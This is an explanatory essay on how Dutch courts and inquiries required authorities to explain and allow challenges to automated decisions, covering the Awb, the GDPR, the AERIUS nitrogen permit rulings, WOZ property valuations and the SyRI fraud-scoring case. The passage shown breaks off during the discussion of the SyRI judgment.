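# Reasons and the right to challenge automated decisions: what Dutch courts and inquiries required, and whether it can govern AI agents

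## How Dutch law makes authorities explain decisions and lets people challenge them

Public authorities in the Netherlands use software to calculate benefits, impose fines, assess permits and pick out files that may involve fraud. Dutch law requires an authority to give reasons for its decisions about a person and lets that person dispute them, first before the authority itself and then before a court. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly with human officials in mind. Since 2017 Dutch courts, parliamentary inquiries and regulators have had to work out what the rules require when people cannot see how the software that affects them works. Their cases concern nitrogen permits, the SyRI fraud-scoring system, childcare benefits, student grants, city welfare checks, the accounts of Uber drivers and the tax authority's fraud lists. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that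 pursue a task over many steps, using tools and data, with limited human direction.

Most of the rules are in the General Administrative Law Act (Algemene wet bestuursrecht, or Awb), which dates from 1994. Its central concept is the decision (*besluit*), a written act of a public authority with legal effect. People can challenge an act in an administrative court only if it is a decision. "Written" includes electronic messages. In 2022 the Amsterdam district court accepted a screenshot of a digital notification as a decision, according to *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of Dutch law on automated government decisions.

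### From the letter to the highest court

Suppose the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefit, compares its files with wage records, concludes that a claimant had earnings she did not report, and intends to cut her benefit. Under Article 4:8 of the Awb, as translated in Legislationline's *General Administrative Law Act* (text as of early 2023), the UWV should normally hear her first, since the information about her came from someone else. In benefit cases, two exceptions remove much of this protection. The authority need not hear a person who has failed in a legal duty to supply information, which is what the UWV suspects of her. It may also skip the hearing when the decision only fixes a sum of money and a later objection could fully undo the harm.

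So the letter may be the first she hears of the matter. It must state the reasons for the cut and tell her where and by when she can object. She has six weeks, starting the day after the agency announces the decision. If she misses the deadline, she loses her case unless she can't reasonably be blamed for the delay.

The objection (*bezwaar*) goes to the UWV itself and costs her nothing. The agency must reconsider its decision, offer her a hearing and let her see the case documents for at least a week beforehand. It has six weeks from the end of the objection period to decide, or twelve if an advisory committee with an independent chair takes part, and it can extend either deadline by six weeks. Meanwhile the cut stands, because an objection does not suspend a decision. To stop the cut, she would have to ask a judge for interim relief.

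If the UWV rejects her objection, she has another six weeks to appeal to the district court. Someone who could have objected but did not generally cannot appeal. According to Rechtspraak's *If you disagree with a decision by a government organisation*, the Dutch judiciary's guide for the public, she needs no lawyer but usually pays a fee. The hearing often takes place within three months of the appeal, and the judge rules within six weeks of the hearing or tells her it will take longer. If she uses her full six weeks each time and nobody asks for an extension, about eight and a half months pass between the letter and the first judgment.

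The subject of a case determines which court hears a further appeal. The Central Appeals Tribunal hears appeals about social security and study grants. Tax disputes go to one of four courts of appeal and then to the Supreme Court. Most other cases, including immigration cases, go to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State. The Netherlands therefore has no single highest court that could settle what every authority must explain about its software.

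### Reasons, careful preparation and the case file

Article 3:2 requires an authority to gather the necessary information about the facts and interests before it decides. If the wage record in the example belonged to another person with a similar name, and nobody at the UWV checked, the agency would have broken this duty. Articles 3:46 and 3:47 make up the duty to give reasons. Article 3:46 requires a decision to rest on sound reasoning, and Article 3:47 requires the authority to state that reasoning when it announces the decision and, if possible, to cite the legal provision it applied.

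The two articles are very short. An explanatory memorandum published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's site for official publications, confirms that Article 3:46 regulates only the soundness of the reasons. Special legislation sometimes lists points the reasons must cover. Neither article mentions data, models or code, so judges have had to work out from general wording what a sound explanation of a computed result contains. Verboeket and van den Brink describe the general principles behind these articles as a safety net where more specific rules are lacking.

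The Awb also relaxes the duty to give reasons in some cases. An authority may leave the reasons out if it can reasonably assume that nobody needs them, for example when it grants an application in full, but it must supply them promptly to an interested party who asks within a reasonable time. It may also refer to someone else's advice, provided that the advice itself contains the reasoning and the person receives it. By analogy, a bare risk score from software would not satisfy that provision, because a number contains no reasoning.

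A claimant who distrusts the stated reasons needs to see the documents behind them. Article 8:42 requires the authority to send the court the documents relating to the case within four weeks of receiving the grounds of appeal. The Supreme Court ruled in August 2018 that these include relevant electronically recorded data. An authority can ask to keep documents secret for compelling reasons, and the court decides whether the reasons are good enough. They never are for material that the authority would have to release under the Open Government Act. If the court agrees that only it may see a document, it can rely on that document only with the other parties' consent. If an authority fails to hand over documents it must provide, the court may draw whatever conclusions it thinks fit.

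A claimant who successfully challenges the reasons for a decision might still end up with the same reduced benefit, but with a proper explanation. The court can give the authority time to repair a defect in its decision. It can also annul the decision but leave its legal effects in place, or uphold a flawed decision if the flaw plausibly harmed nobody.

### Why the choice of an algorithm belongs before a different court

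An authority does not alter anyone's rights merely by starting to use an algorithm. Following a 2021 study by the Council of State, Verboeket and van den Brink conclude that neither choosing to use an automated system nor using it is a decision under Article 1:3. The authority usually doesn't need specific permission from the legislature. It can choose its own tools unless a law provides otherwise, within the limits set by data protection law and the general principles of good administration.

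The claimant can therefore challenge the software in the administrative court only by challenging the decision about her own benefit. Similarly, Article 8:3 bars direct appeals against general regulations and policy rules, but the court may examine such a rule when someone challenges a decision based on it. Anyone who wants a judge to stop the whole system must go to the civil courts, usually arguing that the state is acting unlawfully towards the people it affects. The civil courts also hear class actions against automated processes and challenges to Acts of Parliament, which is how the SyRI case came before the district court of The Hague.

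The same automated process can thus come before both administrative and civil courts. An administrative judge reviews the outcome in one person's file, with the software as background, while a civil judge can examine the system itself but may have no individual result to test it on. Someone whom the software selected for a check that led to nothing has no decision to appeal.

### Three uses of software, and how common they are

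Some software applies fixed legal rules to data such as income, age or speed to calculate a benefit or a fine. Verboeket and van den Brink find that such programs run without human involvement mainly at agencies that issue very many decisions, such as the Tax Administration and DUO, the student finance agency. Anyone who has the rule and the input data can in principle redo the calculation.

Other software scores people or files. A risk score estimates how likely a file is to involve fraud or error, and the authority selects the files with the highest scores for checking. Risk detection was the main use that researchers found when they questioned Dutch authorities in 2018. Redoing the calculation helps much less here, because people usually dispute whether the characteristics that raise a score should count at all.

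Software can also recommend an outcome that an official then adopts or rejects. Many of the authorities in the 2018 research stressed that a civil servant always reviews or further investigates what the algorithm produces. This is their own account, and it does not show how often officials depart from the recommendation. If they never do, the software is in effect making the decision.

The 2018 research found that 48% of the responding authorities used algorithms, including 63% of ministries and 50% of municipalities. For AI, the research organisation TNO found 74 applications in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024. Municipalities accounted for 39% of them. The Netherlands Court of Audit collected reports of 433 AI systems in 2024. Authorities were using 120 of them in practice, not just as experiments. Most of these gather knowledge or streamline internal work and do not directly affect citizens,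 but some support inspection and enforcement.

These 2024 figures are the newest in Verboeket and van den Brink's survey. They are probably too low because registration in the government's public Algorithm Register is voluntary and a significant number of AI systems are missing from it. Counts of AI also provide little information about the fixed-rule programs that send out decisions in bulk.

### What data protection law adds

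The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, binds companies as well as authorities. It applies whether or not there is a *besluit*, but only where someone processes personal data. Article 13 lists what an organisation must tell people when it collects data from them, and Article 14 does the same for data it obtains elsewhere, such as the wage records in the example. Article 15 lets a person ask whether an organisation holds data about them and obtain a copy. The same clause in all three articles requires the organisation to disclose automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making for the person. The clause requires this "at least" for the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so whether it extends to other automated decisions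 is open to dispute.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or European or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome (*Automated individual decision-making*, Eduverse's reprint of the article). Where national law creates the exception, these rights do not automatically apply, but that law must lay down suitable safeguards of its own.

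The Dutch legislature made broad use of this freedom. Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR exempts automated decisions that are necessary for a legal duty or a public task, as long as they involve no profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or behaviour. Jak and Bastiaans (2018) set out the government's reasons in *De betekenis van de AVG voor geautomatiseerde besluitvorming door de overheid*. The government had in mind child benefit, speeding fines and adjustments to student finance, where the law leaves officials almost no discretion and nobody judges an individual by a group's characteristics. It argued that a human check would add nothing in these cases and that people could still object and appeal under the Awb. It also argued that requiring a separate legal basis for each use would keep agencies from changing how they work.

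The advisory division of the Council of State doubted whether such a general exception was compatible with the GDPR, which it read as requiring a specific legal basis. Jak and Bastiaans also prefer specific laws, because the legislature must then consider whether an algorithm is necessary and proportionate and what safeguards it needs. A small difference can also determine whether a decision involves profiling. A speeding fine based only on the measured speed does not, but one that rises with the driver's record may.

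Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Jak and Bastiaans write, citing guidelines from the European data protection authorities, that a decision still falls under the article if an official routinely copies the computer's result. To take it out of the article, the reviewer needs real influence and the authority to decide otherwise. They followed the government's view at the time that selecting someone for checking is not itself a solely automated decision if the risk report leads only to further investigation. But they thought that ordering a company visit or a search based purely on a data analysis might be one.

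These articles may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a November 2025 European Commission proposal that would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests they judge abusive and would reduce the duties under Article 13. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but must still reach a deal with the European Parliament.

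### Explaining the decision, the selection or the system

The claimant in the example may want to know why the UWV cut her benefit, and the duty to give reasons covers this well. If the letter names the month, the employer and the amount, she can check these details against her payslips and dispute them.

She may also want to know why the agency looked at her file, but the Awb gives her much less help with that. Article 3:1 extends the duties of careful preparation and proportionality to acts other than decisions, as far as their nature allows, but not the duty to give reasons. People selected for a check usually get no letter and no deadline for objecting. She could file an access request under the GDPR, or argue that the selection data belong in the case file. The UWV could answer that the unreported earnings are real, however it found them.

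Or she may want to know how the system sorts everyone. Journalists, researchers and interest groups have as much interest in that as she does, and they would use the Algorithm Register, the Open Government Act or a civil case to find out. The UWV might have sound reasons for cutting her payment and still have found her with software that singles out people of one background. She would need figures on everyone the software selected to notice that, and a letter about her own benefit would not contain them.

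## AERIUS: permit software and the duty to publish choices, data and assumptions

The leading Dutch ruling on what an authority must disclose about its software arose from nature permits that the province of Noord-Brabant granted in December 2015 to six livestock farms near a peat bog. Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a conservation group, appealed against all six permits. It complained, among other things, that outsiders could hardly see the assumptions, forecasts and calculations behind AERIUS, the software the province had used. The administrative court of the Council of State ruled on the appeals on 17 May 2017, in Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* and five joined cases (2017).

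### How a farm got its permit

Nitrogen compounds from manure, traffic and industry travel through the air and settle on land, where they acidify and over-fertilise the soil. Of the 162 Dutch nature areas in the European Natura 2000 network, 118 were receiving too much nitrogen. Because nitrogen settles far from its source, a single barn or road could require an assessment for several areas. These assessments were complex and expensive, and permits stalled. The government responded with the Programma Aanpak Stikstof, a nitrogen programme that took effect on 1 July 2015. Under the programme, the government forecast how much nitrogen deposition would fall and allowed new activities over six years to use part of the expected reduction before it had happened.

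A farmer entered the planned barn and animals into AERIUS Calculator, which calculated how much nitrogen would settle at fixed points in the protected areas. AERIUS Register recorded how much room for nitrogen deposition the authorities had allocated. AERIUS Monitor divided each area into one-hectare hexagons and showed the present and forecast deposition in each.

The Calculator's result, in moles of nitrogen (14 grams each) per hectare per year, largely determined what the farmer had to do. Up to 0.05 moles, the farmer needed neither a permit nor a notification. Between 0.05 and 1 mole, a notification was normally enough. Above 1 mole, the farmer needed a permit, and the province could allow an increase only by allocating some of the remaining room. If an area's reserve for small contributions was nearly used up, the permit limit dropped from 1 mole to 0.05. By the end of 2016, authorities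 had received 3,103 notifications and 4,299 permit applications.

One of the six permits allowed a new farm in Deurne with 300 dairy cows, 70 young cattle and 320 pigs. The farm would add at most 2.99 moles of nitrogen, or about 42 grams, per hectare per year to one of the Peel bogs. The province referred to the government's assessment of the whole programme and did not separately assess the farm's effect on the bog. The government had concluded that all the nitrogen deposition the programme made room for would together do no harm.

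Anyone could recalculate the 2.99 moles, because the Calculator was on a public website, along with 190 factsheets about AERIUS. The group had difficulty challenging the room itself. To show that the Deurne farm would harm the bog, it had to show that a national forecast was too optimistic, but it could not see much of what the forecast was based on.

### From a black box to a duty to publish

The Council of State reasoned from European nature law, under which an authority may permit a project only if it is certain that the project will not harm the protected area. The court accepted that a six-year programme cannot avoid assumptions, buffers and margins, but the uncertainty must not be so great that nobody can say whether the programme will harm nature. Judging how great the uncertainty is requires insight into the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme. Later monitoring cannot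 make up for a lack of insight, because the certainty has to exist beforehand.

The court then said that compulsory use of AERIUS makes efficient, partly automated decisions possible, but also creates a risk that people cannot understand or check those decisions, because they do not know which choices officials made or which data and assumptions they used. Anyone who appeals then faces an authority that knows far more about how the result was reached. To the appellant, the programme is a "black box", because they cannot verify why the authority decided as it did or whether the protected area is really safe. The underlying principle is equality of arms, which means that each side must have a fair chance to argue its case against the other.

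To prevent this inequality, the court required the responsible ministers and state secretary to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in time, on their own initiative and in a form accessible to others. People must be able to assess this material or have it assessed, and to dispute it with reasons. The judge must be able to use it to review whether the decision is lawful.

Under this reasoning, a system that its engineers fully understand can still be a black box if the people it affects cannot check it. The duty fell on the members of government responsible for the programme, who had made the disputed choices, and not on the province that signed the permits. In these paragraphs the court relies on the need for real legal protection and cites no article of the Awb. It says the duty exists "in this case", which left open how far the duty would reach. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde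 besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, reads the ruling as confirming a young line of case law on disclosing input data.

### What the court could not trace

The court then applied its test and found gaps in almost everything it examined. The most important gap was in the forecast. The government expected average deposition to fall by 295 moles, from 1,830 in 2012 to 1,535 in 2020, with 245 moles of that drop coming from trends and policies outside the programme. Measurements gave reason to doubt this, because the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000, even though ammonia emissions had fallen by almost 70% since 1990. The province said that the forecast allowed for this discrepancy, but the court found no document that showed how.

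The programme also contained buffers against disappointing results, but nobody could tell whether they were large enough. It assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year as a cautious upper estimate, without stating what growth it expected. New measures for barns, manure and animal feed were supposed to cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year, of which the programme counted on only 6.4. Most of the cut was to come from a voluntary agreement with farming organisations that nobody could enforce, and no document explained why a margin of 7 kilotonnes would cover the risk. Emissions could also rise locally while falling nationally, and the AERIUS documents did not describe how the software allowed for farmers moving animals to farms near the Peel.

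The clearest case of inequality concerned the 0.05-mole threshold. The province said calculations had shown that the combined effect of all the exempt activities was small, at below 4 moles in 95% of the areas and no more than 7 in the rest. Nobody had published these calculations. Because the data files were so large and complex, officials explained the calculations orally in July 2016 at a meeting that included the court's expert advisers, the ministry and RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment. They did not invite the conservation group, and the calculations could not be derived from the slides. The court concluded that neither the group nor the court itself could assess them.

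The group had also cited an inspection campaign in which 59% of farms were breaking the rules on air scrubbers, which remove ammonia from barn air. On this point, the court accepted the province's answer that new rules on electronic monitoring dealt with the problem.

The ministers now had to publish the threshold calculations and justify the margins. The court thought they could probably repair the programme, perhaps by releasing less room. It did not suspend the permits in the meantime, so the farmers could use them at their own risk.

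Most of these gaps were in the assumptions fed into the software, and few were in its calculations. RIVM found that AERIUS processes emissions and models deposition correctly, with no unexplained differences from the systems RIVM uses for other air-quality work. RIVM had taken over management of AERIUS in 2015 and 2016, so it was assessing a tool it was responsible for. Even if the finding is right, it does not answer the group's complaint, because software can calculate correctly with a margin that nobody can justify.

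### Why the nitrogen programme fell

The programme failed in court two years later for a different reason. In the same 2017 ruling, the Council of State had asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a nature assessment may count the benefits of measures that have not yet been carried out or taken effect. The Dutch judges thought this plausible. The European court answered in November 2018 that expected benefits count only if they are certain at the time of the assessment. On 29 May 2019 the Council of State therefore ruled that authorities could not use the programme as a basis for permits.

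Full publication would not have saved the programme, because it allowed new nitrogen deposition immediately on the basis of a fall that was only expected. Other projects that relied on the programme were struck down too. In July 2019 the court used a simplified procedure to annul the plan for the A27 and A12 motorways around Utrecht, in Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201701683/6/R3* (2019). AERIUS stayed in use after the programme ended, and the duty to publish continued to apply.

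### What a road builder has to disclose

By then, Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201602958/1/R6* (18 July 2018) had made the duty more precise. The case concerned the Blankenburg link, a new motorway west of Rotterdam. After the 2017 ruling, the minister had written a new nature assessment for the road so that the case would not have to wait for the European court. The new assessment still used AERIUS Calculator. Natuurmonumenten, a large conservation society, argued that the minister should have published all the input data, on a website or in some other way, even if they filled hundreds of pages.

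The court distinguished custom inputs from standard inputs. The user enters custom inputs for a particular project, such as the type of road, the expected traffic, congestion and the speed limit. Standard inputs are the same for everyone, such as the map of sensitive habitats, the background deposition and the fixed calculation models. The authority must make clear on its own initiative, in or with the decision, which choices it made about the custom inputs. It has to provide the standard data, and the custom data exactly as entered, only if someone asks in good time and, if possible, specifies which data they want.

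The case file must include electronic data, so an authority also cannot justify omitting its custom inputs by saying that they exist only inside a program.

The minister had disclosed enough by this standard. The assessment named the traffic model behind it, the accompanying study listed the calculated effect on each road, and the remaining road characteristics came from a named national monitoring data set. One appendix identified roads only by number, and Natuurmonumenten could not tell which was which. The judges worked out the numbering by comparing tables; for instance, road 22 carried no traffic in the scenario without the new motorway, so it had to be the new motorway. The judges agreed that names would have been clearer but did not count their absence as a defect.

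The minister eventually gave Natuurmonumenten the full input data, about 1,500 pages of maps and tables, on 20 April 2018, six days before the hearing. That was too late under the Awb, and the court kept the pages out of the file because of their size. It did not blame the minister, because it found that Natuurmonumenten had made clear only on 10 April that it wanted the complete data. Natuurmonumenten had complained earlier that "the Aerius calculations" were missing, but the court took this as a question about traffic choices that the published reports already answered, and it rejected the objection.

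Dividing inputs into custom and standard is sensible, because few people would benefit from receiving 1,500 pages they had not asked for. But it moves part of the burden back to the objector, who must know which data exist and request them precisely and early. If an experienced conservation society phrased its request too loosely, a local resident is likely to do worse.

Disclosure can still give objectors an assumption to challenge. In the Blankenburg case, the court accepted that AERIUS ignored the effects of road traffic beyond 3 kilometres, a limit that appeared only in the online factsheets. Objectors later challenged a similar limit, by then 5 kilometres, in a case about extending the A15 near Arnhem. The court found the justification for that limit inadequate and gave the minister time to repair it (Raad van State's *ECLI:NL:RVS:2021:105* (2021)).

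### The same test for the value of a house

On 17 August 2018, a month after the Blankenburg ruling, the Supreme Court applied the idea to property tax. Dutch municipalities value every property each year under a law called the WOZ, commonly using computer models. The models use market data and the characteristics of each property, according to *Van black box naar glass box* (2023), a thesis on these valuations. The owner receives the valuation and a tax bill.

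The Supreme Court cited the 2017 AERIUS ruling and repeated its argument about black boxes and unequal parties. It held that when a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, and the person concerned wants to check the choices, data and assumptions behind it, the authority must make them transparent and verifiable. This duty is broader than the one in the AERIUS ruling because it applies to authorities in general, not just the makers of one programme. It is also narrower, because it arises only when the person wants to check the result, whereas the Council of State required publication without any request.

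An invented example shows what an owner needs. Suppose a municipality values a house at €392,000. Its model puts land at €400 per square metre and derives a price for living space from three recent sales nearby:

| House sold | Price | Land | Price minus land | Living space | Price per m² of living space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €320,000 | 150 m² | €260,000 | 100 m² | €2,600 |
| B | €380,000 | 200 m² | €300,000 | 120 m² | €2,500 |
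| C | €377,000 | 200 m² | €297,000 | 110 m² | €2,700 |

The average is €2,600 per m². The municipality has recorded 120 m² of living space and 200 m² of land for the owner's house, so the model adds €312,000 for the house to €80,000 for the land.

The inputs let the owner look for errors, whereas with only the total she could say little more than that it seems high. She measures her house and finds 110 m². Correcting this error in the data lowers the value to €366,000. She knows that house C had just been renovated and argues that the municipality should not have chosen it for comparison. Without it, the average is €2,550 and the value €360,500. The model also assumes that her house is in average condition, but the roof leaks. If that justifies taking 10% off the value of the building, the total becomes €332,450, about 15% below the original figure.

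She can find the first error with a tape measure. She can find the second only if she knows which sales the model used and something about those houses. She can find the third only if she knows what condition the model assumed, and she probably needs a valuer to defend the 10%. Publishing only the outcomes would give her none of this information. According to the Interdepartementale werkgroep open data WOZ, a government working group, anyone has been able to look up the official value of individual homes online since October 2016. But if the same model also overvalued her neighbour's house, comparing the two values would only make hers look right.

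### What the test wins in practice

Lower courts apply the test within ordinary valuation law, which limits what an owner can gain from it. The municipality must show the judge that the value is not too high. It may do so with new evidence, such as a valuer's comparison with houses sold nearby, even if it never properly explained the original model. If that evidence convinces the judge, the value and the tax bill stay the same, though a municipality that withheld data during the objection may have to pay the owner's costs.

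The cases can also take years. On 29 August 2023 the district court of Midden-Nederland ruled on a valuation of €410,000 based on prices on 1 January 2020 (Rechtbank Midden-Nederland's *ECLI:NL:RBMNE:2023:4543* (2023)). The company that brought the case had a representative with degrees in law and real estate.

Few owners even file an objection. In June 2018, shortly before the Supreme Court's ruling, the Waarderingskamer, which supervises these valuations, reported objections to 1.5% of them, and to 3.8% for properties other than homes (*Staat van de WOZ in 2018* (2018)). The low figure may mean that most owners agree with their valuation, or that they cannot tell whether it is wrong. No-win, no-fee firms have made it cheaper to find out, but since 2024 a new law has reduced the legal costs they can recover.

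The test suited these cases partly because both kinds of software apply known formulas, so an objector who has the inputs can redo the calculation. A model that has learned its weights from thousands of old files is harder to check this way. Even if an authority published the training data and every design choice, the person concerned might still be unable to say why her file scored high. The Council of State itself asked in *Digitalisering wetgeving en bestuursrechtspraak* whether existing administrative law is sufficient for reviewing algorithmic decisions.

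Even when the formulas are known, published data help mainly those who can analyse them. The Peel group benefited from an expert report that the court had requested from its own advisers. In the Blankenburg case, Natuurmonumenten paid the consultancy CE Delft to recalculate the traffic with newer growth scenarios, to show that the road was unnecessary. CE Delft used only the high-growth scenario, whereas the minister had justified the road with the low-growth one, and the court rejected Natuurmonumenten's argument.

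## SyRI: a fraud-scoring law struck down because no one could check it

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (risk indication system), linked government files on the residents of a neighbourhood and picked out those who seemed worth investigating for benefit or tax fraud or for breaking labour law. Unlike people who dispute a permit or a property valuation, most people screened with SyRI had no decision they could appeal. The people it reported on usually never learned of the reports. Opponents therefore went to a civil court and challenged the law behind SyRI. On 5 February 2020 the district court of The Hague ruled that this law had no binding effect.

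### From linked files to a risk report

Officials were linking files long before the SyRI law existed, as The Hague District Court recounts in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they compared water use with household records to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised the project, the ministry's investigators set up a separate environment for linking files, known as the black box, which they used until 2010. Parliament then added SyRI to the SUWI Act, which governs the agencies for work and income, with effect from January 2014. According to an article on the human rights website OpenGlobalRights, the bill passed without meaningful debate, and several legislators later had trouble remembering their role. Its writer helped prepare a UN submission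 against SyRI.

A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run one. Municipalities, the UWV, the Social Insurance Bank, the Tax Administration, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could take part. Their request had to state the project's aim, the data they would supply and the risk model they wanted. Each body judged for itself whether its data were necessary. A steering group of the same organisations, together with the police and the public prosecution service, advised the minister. The minister announced the start of the project in the Government Gazette.

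The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, debts, benefits, pensions, education, housing and immigrants' civic integration duties. The only health insurance information the bodies could supply was whether a person was insured. The advisory division of the Council of State found it hard to think of any personal data outside the list.

The Inlichtingenbureau, a private foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities, linked the files. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, kept the key in a separate file and ran the combined data through the risk model. The State told the court that the model gave points for each indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and compared the total with a cut-off. If someone scored above the cut-off, the foundation used the key to restore that person's identity and sent the file to the ministry.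 The foundation then had four weeks to destroy any data it still held.

The government gave only a few examples of indicators, including a bank balance that had grown very fast within a year and a person receiving both welfare as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for married couples. If a woman's husband moved out, the municipality might start paying her as a single person while the Tax Administration still paid the allowance for a couple. This mismatch could add points to her score even if she had reported the change to both. Whether she went over the cut-off would depend on other indicators and scores that she could not look up.

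Analysts at the labour inspectorate then examined the identified files, removed false positives and decided which people or companies deserved investigation. The minister sent a risk report on each of them to the bodies in the project, and the police and prosecutors could get it on request. A risk report could not be the sole basis for a sanction. When a report concerned housing benefit, for example, the responsible agency would send an inspector to the address and could reclaim the money if the suspicion proved correct, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*.

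The ministry could keep a risk report in a register for up to two years. If the analysts decided against a report, the ministry had to destroy the person's data within four weeks. The law did not require anyone to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or that a report about them existed. Residents could read the announcement in the Government Gazette and ask whether they were in the register. Municipalities could choose to send residents a standard letter beforehand, as happened in one Rotterdam project.

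### What the projects found

Between 2015 and 2018 the government announced five SyRI projects, two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. It carried out two and cancelled the other three, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). Rotterdam's mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, stopped one in the summer of 2019 because "it went too far", according to DutchNews.nl (2019).

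The results from Capelle came out slowly, through three rounds of parliamentary questions. In the first round (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018), Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, told the opposition member Buitenweg that SyRI had produced 137 risk reports, which led to a list of 41 addresses. She said nobody could reconstruct the whole procedure any more, because the ministry had destroyed the data as the law required. She also admitted that the Inlichtingenbureau had destroyed its files from Capelle and Eindhoven almost 18 months too late.

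By then the ministry had had a report on the project since March 2018, but it did not publish one until June 2019. According to the published version, none of the 41 addresses had led to an investigation. In the second round (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2019), the state secretary explained that officials had filled in some data fields wrongly, so the links between the files were of limited use. The published report gave a different but compatible reason, that most of the information was already known or out of date.

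It then turned out that the ministry had published a draft by mistake. Van Ark told parliament that someone had removed the number of investigations from the final version and that she could not find out why (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020). She confirmed that, as far as she could tell, no SyRI report in Capelle had led to an investigation.

According to a widely quoted figure from the same town, inspectors found no violation in 62 of 113 files. The agencies had selected those files through ordinary cooperation under another section of the same act, not through SyRI. The failure of one project does not prove that linking files never finds fraud. But SyRI had labelled 137 people as worth investigating from data, some of which officials had entered wrongly, and those people had no practical way to notice the error.

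### Who sued, and what the State kept secret

In March 2018 a coalition of civil society groups and two well-known writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, sued the State. The groups included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, Privacy First, a civil rights platform and an organisation concerned with the privacy of psychotherapy patients. The trade union federation FNV joined later.

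The court accepted those four groups as claimants but not the writers, who had not shown a concrete link between their private lives and SyRI. It was not enough that SyRI might one day process anyone's data. A resident of a neighbourhood named in the Government Gazette might have had a stronger claim, but would still have had trouble proving that a project had used their file. The groups did not need such proof, because Dutch law lets them sue on behalf of the interests they promote.

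Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, also sent the court a submission. He wrote that SyRI appeared to discriminate against poor people and minorities, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019). In a passage quoted by the American Society of International Law, he called SyRI a significant potential threat to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society". He also compared SyRI with Dutch systems for finding tax fraud among people on middle and higher incomes, which the government had quickly dropped after fierce opposition.

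The State refused to disclose the risk model, its indicators or the data used in any particular project, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. Van Ark had made the same argument to parliament in 2018, saying that publication would reveal the "modus operandi" and that enforcement outweighed the general interest in openness.

The argument is plausible for some indicators. If inspectors treated low water use as a sign that a home was empty, a fraudster who knew this could leave a tap running. The argument is weaker for mismatches between registers, because people avoid those by giving every agency the same information, which honest people should do anyway. It also does not explain why the State gave the judges nothing they could verify. Figures on how often the indicators had pointed to real fraud, for example, would not have helped anyone escape detection.

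### A simple decision tree or a self-learning system

Because of the secrecy, the judges could not establish what kind of system SyRI was. The claimants called it a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning to search large files for patterns nobody had specified beforehand. The advisory division of the Council of State had also linked it to self-learning systems. The State replied that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare existing facts and did not predict who would commit an offence.

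The court said it could not tell whether the State was right. It accepted, based on what members of the government had told parliament, that SyRI did not then use deep learning or data mining. But the legal definition of a risk model did not rule them out, and the ministry could adjust its models or develop new ones. Because the court was reviewing a law, it considered what the law allowed as well as what officials were doing.

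The court sided with the State on one point, finding that the law did not permit random data collection. The categories of data were broad, but the law listed them exhaustively. The court declined to decide whether SyRI was "big data", a term with no clear definition.

Both sides agreed that linking the files amounted to profiling, but they disagreed about how a risk report affected the person concerned. The court found that a report had no legal effect but did significantly affect the person's private life, even if no investigation or sanction followed. The ministry could keep the report for two years without the person knowing, the project's participants could use it, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

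### The fair balance

The court tested the law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Dutch judges may not review Acts of Parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they must set aside laws that conflict with treaty provisions binding on everyone. Under Article 8, the state may interfere with private life only if doing so has a basis in law, serves a recognised aim and is necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, the interference must meet a pressing social need, do no more harm than its aim justifies and be the least intrusive means available.

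The court did not decide whether the law was a clear enough legal basis, because it found that the law failed on other grounds. Both sides agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The court also found a pressing need for action, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI had produced no results and that the government should check applications more strictly instead. The court replied that European case law does not require a state to prove beforehand that an instrument works, and that the claimants had not shown that stricter checks would be enough.

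The law failed because it did not fairly balance this aim against the intrusion into private life. The court held that a state applying new technology has a special responsibility to get this balance right, since people can hardly judge how the technology affects them. To assess the balance, the court drew on three principles of European data protection law: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for specified purposes) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary).

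The court found that the law did not reveal which facts could justify a suspicion, how the model worked or how the inspectorate analysed the hits. The State said the inspectorate had validated the model and verified the indicators, but neither the law nor the evidence in court gave any insight into how it had done so. People therefore could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, and those who passed the screening could not know whether the State had used their data properly.

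The inspectorate's human check did not solve the problem, because nobody outside could see how the analysts made their choice. The data protection authority supervised the system only in general terms and after the fact.

The judges also objected to how the State decided which data to link. Each body considered only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent party assessed beforehand what the combined files would reveal. The steering group could not serve as this check because its advice was not binding and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The government had assessed the privacy risks once, before the GDPR took effect, and could not explain why it had not done so for each project, when there had been only five.

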